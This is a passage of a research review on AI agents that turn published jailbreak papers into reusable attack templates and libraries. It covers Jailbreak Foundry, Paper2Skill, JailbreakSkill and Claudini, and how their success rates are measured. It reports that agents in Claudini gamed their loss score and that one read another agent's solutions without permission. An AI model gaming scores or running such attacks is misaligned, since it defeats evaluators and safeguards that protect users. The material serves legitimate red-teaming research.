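# AI Agents That Collect Reusable Attack Knowledge from Security Papers

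## Published attacks and the agents that collect them

Security researchers routinely publish the attacks they find on AI models and ordinary software, and some AI agents now collect those attacks. An agent is a language model that plans, uses tools and acts over many steps with little human help. The agents that collect attacks read a paper that describes one, rewrite it as a template, which is a standard form that works on new targets, and add the template to a library that they can search and choose from. Developers of these systems mostly call a template a "module" or "skill".

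Developers present such agents as testing tools, since testing whether a model withstands recent attacks requires working versions of those attacks. But attackers could also use a library of working attacks, which makes it dual use.

### Jailbreaks and exploits

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as a request for a phishing email. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what this training should make it refuse. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, a public test suite, write the attacker's task as a search problem. Given a harmful goal G, find a prompt P for which

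JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True

Here LLM(P) is the model's answer, and JUDGE is whatever procedure decides whether the answer serves the goal. Success therefore depends on a judgment about text, and the definition does not require a defect in a program.

An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a flaw in software. A proof of concept often comes before a full exploit. It is a published demonstration that the flaw is usable, and it may do no more than crash the program. The CVE Program defines a CVE identifier (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) as a unique label for one specific vulnerability, so two engineers who cite the same identifier know they mean the same flaw. The program's *About CVE* page describes a catalogue with one record per vulnerability.

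Jailbreaks generally don't get CVE identifiers. OpenAI (2025) assigns these identifiers to flaws in its own products, but it explicitly excludes jailbreaks and has a separate channel for reporting them. NVIDIA explains on its developer site that, under CVE policy, a vulnerability must be a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and that a prompt that makes a model misbehave does not qualify.

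The two kinds of weakness also call for different repairs. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares two attacks that look alike. In SQL injection, text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this with queries that never let the database treat user input as a command. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that a language model will process, such as a job applicant's CV. No equivalent fix exists, because a model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next piece of text. The post does not cover jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker and there may be no hidden text, but the difficulty seems to carry over. In both cases the defender has to distinguish harmful text from harmless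 text, and harmful text can be paraphrased in endless ways.

Developers instead make attacks less likely to succeed. According to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), from the practitioner's newsletter Resilient Cyber, researchers reported a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, responded by training a better classifier, a smaller AI system that watches conversations and blocks risky ones. It stopped that technique in over 99% of cases. This is an unusual patch by software standards, because it works most of the time against one known technique, and Anthropic considers full robustness probably impossible for any model. Resilient Cyber also reports that the company has proposed a severity score for jailbreaks, modelled on the one the software industry uses for vulnerabilities. One of its four criteria is how far a jailbreak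 takes the user beyond what existing tools already allow.

Stored jailbreaks therefore become outdated differently from stored exploits. An exploit stops working on machines that have the fix, and an advisory normally gives the date of the fix. Chao and colleagues tested the most popular prompt from a website that collected hand-written jailbreaks. It succeeded on 90% of requests to Vicuna, an open model, and on none to Llama-2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They thought OpenAI had probably patched its models against such a well-known prompt, but they had to infer this from the prompt's failure.

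### Why researchers publish attacks

The oldest reason to collect published attacks is that defences look better than they are until someone attacks them seriously. *On Adaptive Attacks* (2020) reviewed five years of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a machine-learning model. Researchers had repeatedly proposed defences after testing them only against static and fairly weak attacks, and stronger attacks promptly broke them. The remedy is to test a defence with an adaptive attack, which is tailored to that defence, and published attacks give its designer a starting point.

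*On Adaptive Attacks* also claimed that nobody could automate this tailoring, which is no longer true. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that write new attack algorithms on their own, and proposes that any new defence should at least have to withstand such agents.

Developers can also use attacks as training material. Chao and colleagues expect their archive of successful prompts to help developers train models to refuse them. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, another test suite, made an automated attack part of training. The resulting model resisted that attack better than earlier defences did, and they cite this as a reason to develop attacks and defences together.

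Publishing attacks also lets other researchers check the results. Many jailbreak papers withhold their prompts or code for fear of misuse, and Chao and colleagues complain that nobody can reproduce many of their results as a consequence. Chao and colleagues showed all of their own material to leading AI companies and then released it. They argued that most attack code was already public, that search engines already supply most of what the jailbroken models would reveal, and that the archive would help defenders. These arguments are slightly in tension, because a tidy, tested collection that saves defenders work presumably saves attackers some of the same work.

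In software, the case for sharing a proof of concept is more practical. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, speakers asked people who report flaws to include a proof of concept, tests and, if possible, a proposed patch. AI tools have increased the number of reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms, and a proof of concept lets an overworked maintainer confirm that the flaw is real. This is a reason to send the proof of concept to the maintainer, but it supports publication only once a fix exists. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker privately and publishes after there has been time for a fix. OpenAI, for instance, asks finders to keep flaws confidential while it works on a fix.

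### Counting successes

Papers on jailbreaks report an attack success rate. Mazeika and colleagues define it as the percentage of test cases that elicit the forbidden behaviour from the target model:

attack success rate = test cases that the judge counts as successes ÷ all test cases

The same attack can have different success rates depending on whether successes are counted per attempt or per request. Suppose a tester makes three attempts at each of 10 forbidden requests, and 6 of the 30 attempts succeed, spread across 5 requests. The success rate is 20% per attempt (6 of 30), but 50% per request (5 of 10) if one success is enough. *JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the more generous per-request method, counting a request as a success if its best attempt passes the threshold. This is a reasonable model of a patient attacker, but the resulting rate shouldn't be compared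 with one from a test that allowed only one attempt per request.

The choice of judge affects the results as much as the arithmetic does. People can't practically read the output of every attack against every model, so most studies use an automated judge, a program (usually another language model) that reads each answer and decides whether the attack worked. Chao and colleagues compared six automated judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 300 pairs of prompts and answers, a third of them deliberately harmless. The experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time. The best judge, Meta's Llama-3-70B with a custom prompt, matched the majority vote in 90.7% of cases, and GPT-4 matched it in 90.3%. A simple rule that looks for certain phrases matched it in only 56.0% and flagged 64.2% of the harmless answers as jailbreaks. Llama Guard, a model built as a safety filter, missed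 60.9% of the real jailbreaks.

So a gap of a few points between two attacks deserves little weight, even when the same good judge scored both. Judges probably make most of their errors on answers that partly comply. Flat refusals seem easy to judge, since the judge Chao and colleagues chose scored several attacks at exactly 0%.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens (word fragments) a tester lets the model produce could change an attack's measured success rate by up to 30% when success was judged by phrase matching, as in earlier work. Papers had not standardised this setting, and the team counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups among them. They concluded that comparisons across papers were "effectively meaningless".

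### Rebuilding attacks by hand

Three test suites from early 2024 tried to standardise how attacks are tested. HarmBench ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, using 510 harmful behaviours and a fixed answer length. *EasyJailbreak* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt 11 published attacks from interchangeable parts in one framework and ran them on 10 models. JailbreakBench uses 100 harmful behaviours, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic to expose defences that refuse everything. It also keeps a public ranking and an archive of prompts that other researchers can add to.

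All three depended on people to keep them current. Someone had to notice a new paper, work out how its attack worked, and write or submit a version that fitted the suite. Zhou and colleagues called this reimplementation time-consuming and error-prone because many authors release no source code. Two years later, *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bottleneck. Engineers have to understand each paper, adapt the attack to the framework, and check that it performs as reported. New attacks therefore enter a suite weeks or months late, and until they do, a model can look robust simply because the suite is out of date. The quality of each implementation also depends on who wrote it.

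Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Paper2Skill* why copying a jailbreak's example prompt from a paper is not enough to reuse the attack. The prompt fits only one request. To use the method on another, a tester has to recover what the attack relies on, when it applies, the order of its steps, and whether later steps depend on the model's answers. Papers scatter this information across the main text, worked examples, algorithms and experimental settings, and sometimes leave it out.

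By 2025 language models could do some of that reading. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the EasyJailbreak team, built an early example called *AutoRedTeamer*. One of its agents searches an academic database for jailbreak papers from the past year and scores each for novelty and reported performance. It then writes code for the promising attacks and tests them on a sample of HarmBench, which was built by hand. The agent reworks attacks that succeed less than 30% of the time and adds those that pass to the library.

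Ordinary software had its shared collections much earlier, in exploit frameworks such as Metasploit, which store many exploits behind one common interface.

### Three kinds of system

The systems that followed in 2026 all build up attack knowledge, but they get it from different places.

Some systems, such as Jailbreak Foundry and the more recent Paper2Skill, convert a published paper into a reusable version of its attack. A faithful conversion produces an attack that was already public, so any benefit to attackers or defenders should come mainly from speed and convenience.

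Other systems learn from their own attempts. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attacks AI coding agents and records why the attack worked for each weakness it confirms. It works from traces of what the target did and can find weaknesses that no paper describes.

Claudini derives new attacks from old ones. Its agents start with a library of more than 30 earlier methods and try to improve on them, and each method they write joins the library for the next round. Defenders who prepare only for published attacks could miss attacks developed this way.

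Real systems combine these approaches. Wen and colleagues started their library with 16 skills that they distilled from published attacks. Their system then sorts its failures, looks for patterns in them, and revises old skills, combines them or writes new ones. Besides converting papers, AutoRedTeamer proposes its own attacks that recombine ideas from what it has read. Researchers can't tell from a success rate alone whether the useful part came from a paper, from practice or from recombination. They also need the attack's lineage, the record of which earlier attacks it descends from.

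## What a reusable attack template is and how faithful it is to its paper

In Chao and colleagues' notation, a saved prompt is a single prompt P that usually serves a single harmful goal G. A template is a procedure that produces such prompts. If T stands for the template, a tester gives it a goal and gets back a prompt for that goal:

P = T(G)

One template can therefore work for a hundred goals, including goals that don't appear in its paper. Every template takes a new goal and returns something to send to the model. Some return one prompt, others return a series of messages, and some also use the model's earlier answers.

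The paper behind a template describes T in prose, mixed in with motivation, experiments and results. A proof of concept often covers a single target, and its author may not have tried to make it work on others. A benchmark supplies the list of goals, the models to attack and the judge, which the template leaves open. The attack success rate depends on all three, so a template has no success rate of its own. Fang and colleagues likewise write the rate as a function of dataset, model, judge and protocol in their conference slides on Jailbreak Foundry.

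For the simplest attacks, a template is hard to tell apart from a saved prompt because it is little more than fixed wording with a gap for the request. The attack itself takes up 18 lines of code in one Jailbreak Foundry module and 810 in another.

### Templates in code and templates in words

Jailbreak Foundry came out in February 2026 and was an oral presentation at that year's ICML, a large machine-learning conference. It writes its templates as code. A planner reads the paper and writes a specification, which a coder turns into a module. An auditor then compares the module with the specification and sends it back if anything is missing or different, up to a fixed number of rounds. All three can consult the paper's original code where it is public. The modules share code for routine jobs such as contacting models and keeping logs. According to Fang and colleagues, this shared code makes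 up 82.5% of the average module, and the rest is specific to the attack.

Paper2Skill, from November 2026, stores its templates as written instructions. Its first part reads an attack paper and extracts the steps of the attack, with references to the passages that support them. The second part checks this record and turns it into a package of instructions by fixed rules, without calling a language model again. The third part is a runner shared by all packages, so nobody has to write a new program for each paper. A language model in the runner reads the package, writes a test case for a given request, and passes it on to the target model and the judge.

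*CIPHER* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a converter for attacks on image generators. It uses a planner, an implementer and an auditor, much like Jailbreak Foundry, but it also rebuilds each paper's own test procedure. Papers on image generators differ in the model they attack, the safety filter they try to pass and how they define success, so a faithful attack run in the wrong test would still give the wrong result.

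Whether a template is code or instructions could affect its fidelity, because a computer executes code as written, while a language model has to interpret instructions and may not follow them. *SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 11 written skills for which following the procedure is part of getting the task right. Average adherence was between 26.2% and 54.0% when the models worked directly from the text, and reached up to 100% once a compiler had translated the procedures into code. These percentages may not apply to Paper2Skill, since SIGIL covers agent skills in general and writing one test case is probably easier than carrying out a long procedure. Still, a written package can fail either because it misdescribes the attack or because the model reading it does something else.

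### Success rates before and after conversion

The usual test of a template is to run it in the setting its paper used and compare the success rates. Fang and colleagues did this for 30 attacks from 26 papers. They had the original code for 22 of the attacks and worked from the text alone for the other 8. Converting an attack into a module took 28.2 minutes on average, ranging from 3 to 96, and nobody wrote any of the modules by hand. The modules' success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones.

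That mean is of little use for judging any single module, because differences in opposite directions cancel. For example, one module fell 16.0 points short of its paper and another came out 16.4 points above, so together they add almost nothing to the mean. The differences across all 30 modules range from −16.0 to +20.0, with fourteen modules doing worse than their papers, fourteen doing better and two matching exactly. The mean absolute gap, which ignores the direction of each difference, is 5.7 points as reported. Three of the printed differences don't match the rates printed beside them. Recalculating from those rates gives a mean absolute gap of 5.9 points and leaves the signed mean at +0.26.

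In a plain-language summary for the conference, Fang and colleagues say that the modules usually matched the published rates. This is fair if a match means coming within ten points, which 24 of the 30 modules did. Eighteen came within five points.

Part of the cancelling occurs because rates can't exceed 100%. Half of the published rates were above 90%, which left them much more room to fall than to rise. After conversion, those 15 attacks averaged 3.2 points lower and the other 15 averaged 3.7 points higher. These changes happen to balance, so the overall mean is close to zero.

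Repairs also raised the mean. When a module fell more than 10 points short of its paper, another agent looked for the cause and patched it. This reduced the average shortfall of the six modules involved from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without the patches, the overall mean would have been about −1.5. Modules that exceeded their papers' results by more than 10 points did not go through this process, although an attack that succeeds 20 points more often than the original presumably differs from it. Fang and colleagues attribute that overshoot, the largest, partly to more reliable retries, which make the module a better attack but arguably a less faithful copy. Sheng and colleagues investigate large misses in either direction, and their rules forbid any repair that changes the attack or tunes its settings towards the published number.

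Averages hide even larger differences in Paper2Skill. Wu and colleagues compared six of their packages with the original studies over 1,960 planned tests. The packages had a mean success rate of 72.65%, against 72.86% in the papers, but individual results ranged from 34.0 points below the published rate to 37.5 points above it. Only one package came within five points. Wu and colleagues say that the close means do not establish equivalent effectiveness. They ran each method once, and about 10% of the planned tests ended without a definite judgment, which they counted against the attack.

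| System | Attacks compared | Mean difference (points) | Mean absolute difference (points) | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak Foundry | 30 | +0.26 | 5.9 (reported as 5.7) | −16.0 to +20.0 |
| CIPHER | 11 | −1.7 | 3.3 | −10.9 to +7.9 |
| Paper2Skill | 6 | −0.2 | 16.7 | −34.0 to +37.5 |

Differences are the template's rate minus the published rate. The systems converted different papers, so the table can't be used to rank them. All three have a mean difference near zero, even though their amounts of error differ considerably.

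### Why a matching rate is weak evidence

A template could also match its paper's success rate without being a faithful copy. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability and gives conditions for comparing two such estimates, including that success is counted the same way in both. It describes a published comparison in which one method got 392 tries at each request and the other got one, so the first method's higher rate is nearly meaningless.

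The judge's errors are harder to see. Suppose an attack truly succeeds on a share *a* of requests. The judge recognises a share *h* of the real successes and wrongly counts a share *f* of the failures. On average the measured rate is then

measured rate = *h* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems are equally vulnerable, with *a* = 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems (*h* = 0.76 and *f* = 0.16 on the first, 0.90 and 0.30 on the second). Used in reverse, the same formula converts a measured rate of 60% to a true rate of 50% with the second pair of values, but 73% with the first. A template and its original could therefore have the same measured rate even though their true rates differ by more than 20 points.

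This matters for conversion because converters can't always use the original judge. Three of the 30 attacks originally used human judges, and Fang and colleagues substituted GPT-4o. CIPHER's results show how much the definition of success can matter. Two of its modules exactly matched published rates of 100% for getting past a safety filter. Their rates fell to 53.0% and 50.3% on the same image model and prompts when the team allowed one attempt per prompt and had a common judge look at the image itself. Many of the images that passed the filter no longer showed what the prompt had asked for.

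The target model has an even larger effect. Wu and colleagues converted 30 studies into one package each, generated test cases from the packages, and ran the same cases on three models. The cases succeeded 90.56% of the time on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 31.25% on GPT-5.5 and 11.44% on Claude Opus 4.8. Each figure is based on 4,800 tests, so chance can't explain the gap. However, the figures depend on an automated safety classifier, which labels an answer as unsafe without checking whether it does everything the request asked for. Fang and colleagues also found wide differences across ten models when they ran their modules. Comparing a result with a published rate is therefore only informative on the model the paper used. For most of the 30 attacks in Jailbreak Foundry, that was GPT-4 or GPT-4o, both now old.

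Another experiment in Paper2Skill produced the most awkward result for using success rates to measure fidelity. Wu and colleagues gave the converter different parts of nine papers and tested the resulting packages on GPT-4o, with 180 planned tests for each kind of input. The success rate was 60.56% with excerpts from the beginning, middle and end of each paper, and 33.33% with the same amount of text from the beginning alone. This fits the complaint that papers scatter the necessary details. But the rate was still 32.22% with a single paragraph of background, chosen because it was not about the method, and only 35.00% with an automatically chosen paragraph about the method.

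A package built from background material can't be a faithful copy of an attack that the material doesn't describe. Its successes must have come from somewhere else, most likely from the language models that wrote the packages and the test cases. Those models were already trained on a good deal of text about jailbreaks. Some of the requests may also have been easy. A working template may therefore contain little from its paper. Zhou and colleagues did not separately test whether the attacks in AutoRedTeamer's library matched their papers.

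### Checking the content

The alternative is to compare the template with the paper directly. Jailbreak Foundry's auditor does a version of this, but it checks each module's code against the planner's specification rather than the paper. It accepts a module only if every required element is present and behaves as specified. If the planner misreads the paper, a module can pass the audit and still be wrong. The paper's original code offers some protection, but the auditor consults it mainly where the specification is unclear.

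The planner seems to be the weak point. When Fang and colleagues used a different model as the planner, success on one complex attack dropped from 100% to 46%. Removing the planner lowered it only to 94%. A poor specification was worse than none, presumably because the coder followed it. Removing the auditor lowered success by 2.0, 16.4 and 5.2 points on the three attacks they tried.

They also checked the modules for four attacks by hand, comparing each with the original code on eight criteria, such as the core steps, the order of operations and the settings, each worth up to two points. The modules scored 12, 13, 15 and 16 out of 16, and all four passed. The one that scored 13 had a success rate 13.5 percentage points above its paper's, so a module can have essentially the right content and still produce a rather different success rate. In a smaller check, the original and converted versions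 of one attack succeeded and failed on the same three requests. The conference slides describe these checks as "not an exhaustive trace proof" for the 30 modules. All four attacks scored by hand came with the authors' code, so none of the modules built from text alone were scored this way.

Wu and colleagues tried to put a number on content. Their method-fidelity score combines precision *P*, the share of a package's statements that the paper supports, with recall *R*, the share of the paper's core facts that the package keeps:

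fidelity score = 100 × 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

Partly supported statements and partly kept facts count as half. The score is a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low, so a package can't score well by repeating one correct fact or by including every core fact and adding invented ones. Language models scored the packages against a list of core facts drawn up independently of the packages.

Wu and colleagues applied the score to 30 packages, three from each of ten papers. Precision averaged 90.00%, recall 86.00% and the fidelity score 87.94. Three of the packages contained at least one severe error. The recall figure means that roughly one core fact in seven was missing. A missing fact could be harmless, or it could be the one that makes the attack work.

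They then compared these packages with packages made in two simpler ways. Packages written without the structured record of the attack's steps scored 69.03 for fidelity, and 23.33% had severe errors. Packages made with the record but without references to the source scored 77.48, and 16.67% had severe errors. The success rate was also highest for the full system, at 87.50%, followed by 69.17% without references and 62.17% without the record.

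The experiment doesn't establish that the structured record and the references produced these gains. The full system's packages came from an archive, and Wu and colleagues could not determine which inputs, model settings or computing budget had produced them. They built the other packages from new excerpts of at most 4,096 tokens per paper. In their experiment on source material, changing the excerpt moved the success rate by 27 points, slightly more than the difference between the full system and the weaker alternative. The full system may therefore have done better simply because it was given more of each paper. Wu and colleagues call the comparison descriptive, and the 10% error rate is better read as a measurement of one batch of packages than as proof that the design works.

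Paper2Skill's runner also limits fidelity because it sends messages it has prepared in advance. Several published attacks instead adjust each message to the target's last answer or search through many candidates. Their packages can describe that behaviour, but the current runner can't carry it out without more logic.

### What the authors' code adds

Fang and colleagues tested how much an attack's code helps a converter, which matters to researchers deciding whether to release theirs. They converted each of five attacks once from the paper alone and once from the paper plus the code. The mean success rate was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code, a gain of 19.8 points. Individual gains ranged from about 5 points to 48.6 and were largest for attacks with a lot of supporting machinery. The code mostly settled details that the papers had left open, such as default settings and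 how to handle retries.

The 19.8-point gain probably overstates the benefit for a typical paper. Fang and colleagues chose the five attacks partly because they included those with the largest gains over their published rates, and two of the five come from the same paper. The originals averaged 77.0%. The text-only versions were 10.5 points below that and the versions with code were 9.3 points above it, so the code made the attacks more effective but brought them only slightly closer to the published results.

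The full set of 30 gives a smaller estimate. The eight modules built from text alone averaged 4.5 points below their papers, while the 22 built with code averaged 2.0 points above. The text-only modules had a slightly smaller mean absolute gap, at 5.2 points against 6.2. The two groups cover different attacks, and researchers who release code may also write clearer papers or study more complicated methods. Still, all eight text-only attacks were converted without usable code, and two of those modules did better than their papers.

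For image generators, the code seems to matter more for accuracy. CIPHER's mean absolute error was 1.4 points for seven attacks with public code and 6.6 points for four without. The largest error, 10.9 points, was on an attack for which a specially trained model and its training data were withheld, and Sheng and colleagues could reproduce only a simpler version. One of the four attacks without code still came within 0.3 points.

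Outside security, agents are much worse at reproducing a paper's results when they don't have its code. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, gave four agents 100 machine-learning papers and asked them to reproduce one central result from each. The best agent succeeded on 41% of papers that came with code, data and trained models, and on 27% of those that lacked the trained model. On papers that lacked code, a different agent did best, at 15%. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) finds a similar weakness on 85 claims from that field, where agents were far from reliable, especially when they had to rebuild a procedure from the text of a paper. Their main problems were incomplete procedures and departures from the method, and writing the code was less of an obstacle.

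Jailbreaks are probably easier to convert than most research. Many need no training run, the code is short, and a test on a few requests quickly shows whether they work at all. The papers also use different standards: Salunkhe and colleagues count a result as reproduced only if it falls within a set tolerance, while Fang and colleagues include all 30 modules in their total, even the one that missed by 16 points. The difference between 15% and a full set of working modules is therefore partly due to how each paper defines success.

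### What conversion costs

Paper2Skill's records separate the cost of making a package from the cost of using it, measured in tokens that language models read or write. Converting a paper took 33,166 tokens on average over six papers, including failed attempts. Preparing and generating a test case from a finished package took 70,317. A single test case therefore costs about twice as much as the conversion. For a tester who runs one package on 100 requests:

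conversion: 33,166 tokens

100 test cases: 100 × 70,317 = 7,031,700 tokens

conversion's share: 33,166 ÷ 7,064,866 ≈ 0.5%

Sending the cases to the target model and judging the answers adds roughly 3,700 tokens per case, which hardly changes conversion's share. The token counts somewhat exaggerate the cost of test cases, because about 80% of the tokens for generating them were cached input, text that the provider had already processed and usually bills at a discount. Without those tokens, a test case takes about 14,400 tokens and conversion's share rises to 2.3%, which is still small. Testers can also reuse a case on several models, as Wu and colleagues did with their 30 packages, which spreads the cost of generating it over more tests.

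Wu and colleagues point out that Jailbreak Foundry used 3.86 million tokens per paper on a sample of 12 attacks, about 116 times as many as Paper2Skill. This comparison overstates Paper2Skill's advantage, because 3.24 million of those tokens were cached and Jailbreak Foundry produces a tested program, while Paper2Skill leaves much of the work until someone asks for a test case. After about 55 cases, Paper2Skill has used as many tokens as Jailbreak Foundry needs to convert a paper. Jailbreak Foundry's modules also use tokens when they run, and some use a great many, so neither system clearly uses fewer tokens overall.

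Automatic conversion mainly saves the skilled labour of rebuilding each attack by hand and the weeks or months of delay this causes. It barely changes the computing bill, most of which comes from the test cases. Someone who already has a working converter gains little computing time by downloading a finished package, because the download saves fewer tokens than one test case uses. A package that somebody has checked against the paper would be more useful. The token counts don't include that checking, and three of 30 packages had severe errors, so a tester who needs a faithful copy still has to check the package.

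## Lineages: whether a growing collection is worth more than its parts

Systems that collect attacks attract both interest and worry because people think a library of attacks becomes more useful as it grows. An agent accumulates attacks when it keeps those it has collected or written and uses them in later work. An attack's lineage is like a family tree, in which a revised attack has one parent, a combination has two or more, and an attack based on a new idea has none.

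Accumulation could help in three ways, each of which needs different evidence. A library may cover more cases than its best member, it may help an agent derive new attacks, and it may keep improving with use, so that later attacks succeed more often or take fewer attempts.

### Covering more cases

The coverage claim is true almost by definition. If *S*ᵢ is the set of requests on which template *i* succeeds, a library of *n* templates covers the union of those sets, which can't be smaller than the largest of them:

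|*S*₁ ∪ *S*₂ ∪ … ∪ *S*ₙ| ≥ max |*S*ᵢ|

Adding a template can't shrink the union, and even a template that works only once may enlarge it. The interesting questions are how much the union grows and how many extra attempts that takes.

Wen and colleagues ran each of JailbreakSkill's 16 starting skills once on every request in two benchmarks, AdvBench (520 requests) and HarmBench (400), against eight models. Choosing the best skill for each model and benchmark in hindsight gave a success rate of 54.0%, while at least one of the 16 skills succeeded on 72.6% of requests. The skill with the best overall average succeeded on only 42.1%, and it failed on every AdvBench request against one of the models.

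The 72.6% also involves 16 attempts per request instead of one, and extra attempts help even without variety. If every attempt had an independent 54% chance of success, two attempts would be enough to pass the figure for the whole library:

1 − (1 − 0.54)² = 78.8%

Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again, so repeating one skill would gain less than this. But without a test that repeats the best skill 16 times, we can't tell how much of the 18.6-point difference comes from variety. Wen and colleagues present the 72.6% as a measure of coverage, not as a result under a fixed budget. They also found that, on average, 10.8 of the 16 skills per model solved at least one HarmBench request that every other skill missed. This suggests real variety, although some of those successes could be luck.

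A fairer comparison gives every method the same number of attempts. With at most ten per request, JailbreakSkill averaged 72.0% on AdvBench and 68.1% on HarmBench. The strongest competing method, TAP, scored 70.9% and 54.6%. TAP has no library and uses its attempts to refine prompts for the current request. JailbreakSkill led by 13.5 points on HarmBench but only 1.1 on AdvBench. On AdvBench, TAP did better against GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and JailbreakSkill's higher average came from its results on other models, most of which were easier to attack.

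AutoRedTeamer is an older, less favorable example. Zhou and colleagues started its library with four human-written attacks, and its agent added eight more. Against Llama-3.1-70B, the human-written attacks alone succeeded on 75% of requests, the agent's additions alone on 78%, and the full library on 82%. But when the team tested the best combinations separately, a pair of the original four attacks reached 83%. For this one model, two well-chosen original attacks did as well as the system with all twelve, although the team picked the pair after the fact, which slightly inflates its score.

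### Deriving new attacks

*Claudini* tests most directly whether a library helps agents invent. It gave two agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, either 33 earlier attack methods with their results or just one method. The agents then wrote and tested new algorithms. Their score was a loss, which measures how unlikely the target model is to produce a chosen text. Lower is better, and zero would mean that the model was certain to produce it.

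Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 with one method. For GPT-5.5, the losses were 1.06 and 6.03. But agents with the full library also started from a considerably stronger method than the one given to the other agents. It was the strongest in the library and had a loss of 3.78 on this target before any tuning. Part of the gap may therefore come from the better starting point, which a single good method could also have provided.

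Internet access, by contrast, may have helped the agents with one method. They could search the web, although their instructions did not suggest looking for earlier attacks. Opus 4.6 found another published method by itself and downloaded a small model to use with it. GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted the settings of the method it had. At one point it noticed another agent's run on the same computers, read that agent's solutions and tried to build on them, so the team stopped it and restarted from an earlier point. The experiment therefore compares a curated library with whatever an agent can find for itself, and an agent without web access might have done even worse.

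The choice of agent also mattered. With the full library, the open model Kimi K2.6 came close to Opus 4.6, while another open model, GLM-5.1, did worse than the best earlier method after ordinary automatic tuning.

The derived methods also worked on tasks the agents had not practised on. In separate runs against an open safety filter from OpenAI, the best agent-written methods succeeded on 75% and 80% of 40 new requests, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier method. In a prompt-injection test against a model hardened against such attacks, methods agents had developed on unrelated models had a 100% success rate, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after tuning.

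The improvement didn't hold on Llama-2-7B, even though the agent had used that model during development. The method that gave Opus 4.6 its best loss scored 4.49 there, worse than several older methods, the best of which scored 3.41 without tuning. All of these attacks also require full access to the target's internals. They can be run on models with public weights, or by developers testing their own systems, but an outsider can't run them directly on a closed model such as GPT-5.5.

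### What the family trees contain

*Claudini* also traces where the new methods came from. In the run that produced the loss of 0.12, Opus 4.6 wrote 124 versions, and at least 87 of them changed only the settings of an earlier version. The agent produced the best one by merging two of its earlier versions, both built on the same published algorithm, and then trying 46 variants with different settings.

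Tuning doesn't explain the whole result. For comparison, the team gave a standard tuning program 100 trials on each of 25 earlier methods. Its best loss was 1.41, which the agent had beaten by its sixth version, a combination of two published methods. The tuning program could only adjust each method separately, so this is decent evidence that recombination adds something. Recombination is also the part of the process that most obviously needs a library.

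New ideas were rare, and most were ways to get a stuck search moving again. The two best agents, Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same main idea. The team suspects its set-up held the agents back, because they could test only complete attacks and not half-formed ideas, and it calls the results a lower bound on what such agents can do. That seems reasonable, although the experiments don't test it.

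Some branches of the tree improve the score without producing better attacks. In one 189-version run against the safety filter, the agent ran out of real improvements at around version 95 and began to game the score, for instance by breaking a length limit and starting new runs from the answers of old ones. The measured loss fell sharply, with no benefit on new targets. GPT-5.5 found a different shortcut within eight attempts, producing a version with a lower loss than anything from Opus 4.6. The team excluded that version from the main comparison, and in the prompt-injection test it did worse than older methods after tuning. A long lineage with steadily improving scores can therefore be misleading unless someone tests the descendants on cases the agent hasn't seen.

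Systems that attack models only through ordinary text queries show smaller gains from derivation. One example is MemoAttack, built by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, which records the lineage of every stored attack. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) reports that the full system succeeded on 93.33% of 150 requests to the open model Qwen3.5, compared with 86.00% when it could reuse stored attacks but not revise them or invent new ones. Both versions had the same limit of 80 attempts per request, so derivation added about 11 successes.

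JailbreakSkill's descendants vary a lot in how well they transfer between models. Wen and colleagues took seven skills that had solved many previously unsolved requests and tested them on new requests, with one attempt each. On requests from the original benchmarks, the skills' average success rate was 36.2% on the models they were developed against, 40.6% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 25.6% on GLM 5.2. One skill fell from 44.4% on its original model to zero on GLM 5.2. Some derived attacks clearly carry over to other models, but success on one model is weak evidence that an attack will work on another.

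Combining recorded weaknesses can also make attacks less successful. Mao and colleagues had their system, AHA, build single attacks from pairs of related weaknesses it had recorded in AI agents. Compared with using one weakness at a time, this raised the success rate by 4.44 and 6.12 percentage points in two test scenarios and lowered it by 7.14 in the third.

### Improving with use

JailbreakSkill's main result is that its library improves as the system learns from failure. After a first round with the 16 original skills, the system writes new ones for the requests that remain unsolved. Wen and colleagues report that this raised the average success rate on five models by 17.5 points on AdvBench and 13.4 on HarmBench. But the first round allowed ten attempts per request and the second added up to 20 more, so the gains reflect both a better library and up to three times as many attempts.

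Their results for rival methods help separate the two, because the team tested those methods with both 10 and 30 attempts. The table gives average success rates over the same five models, calculated from the published results for each.

| Method | AdvBench, 10 → 30 attempts | Gain (points) | HarmBench, 10 → 30 attempts | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
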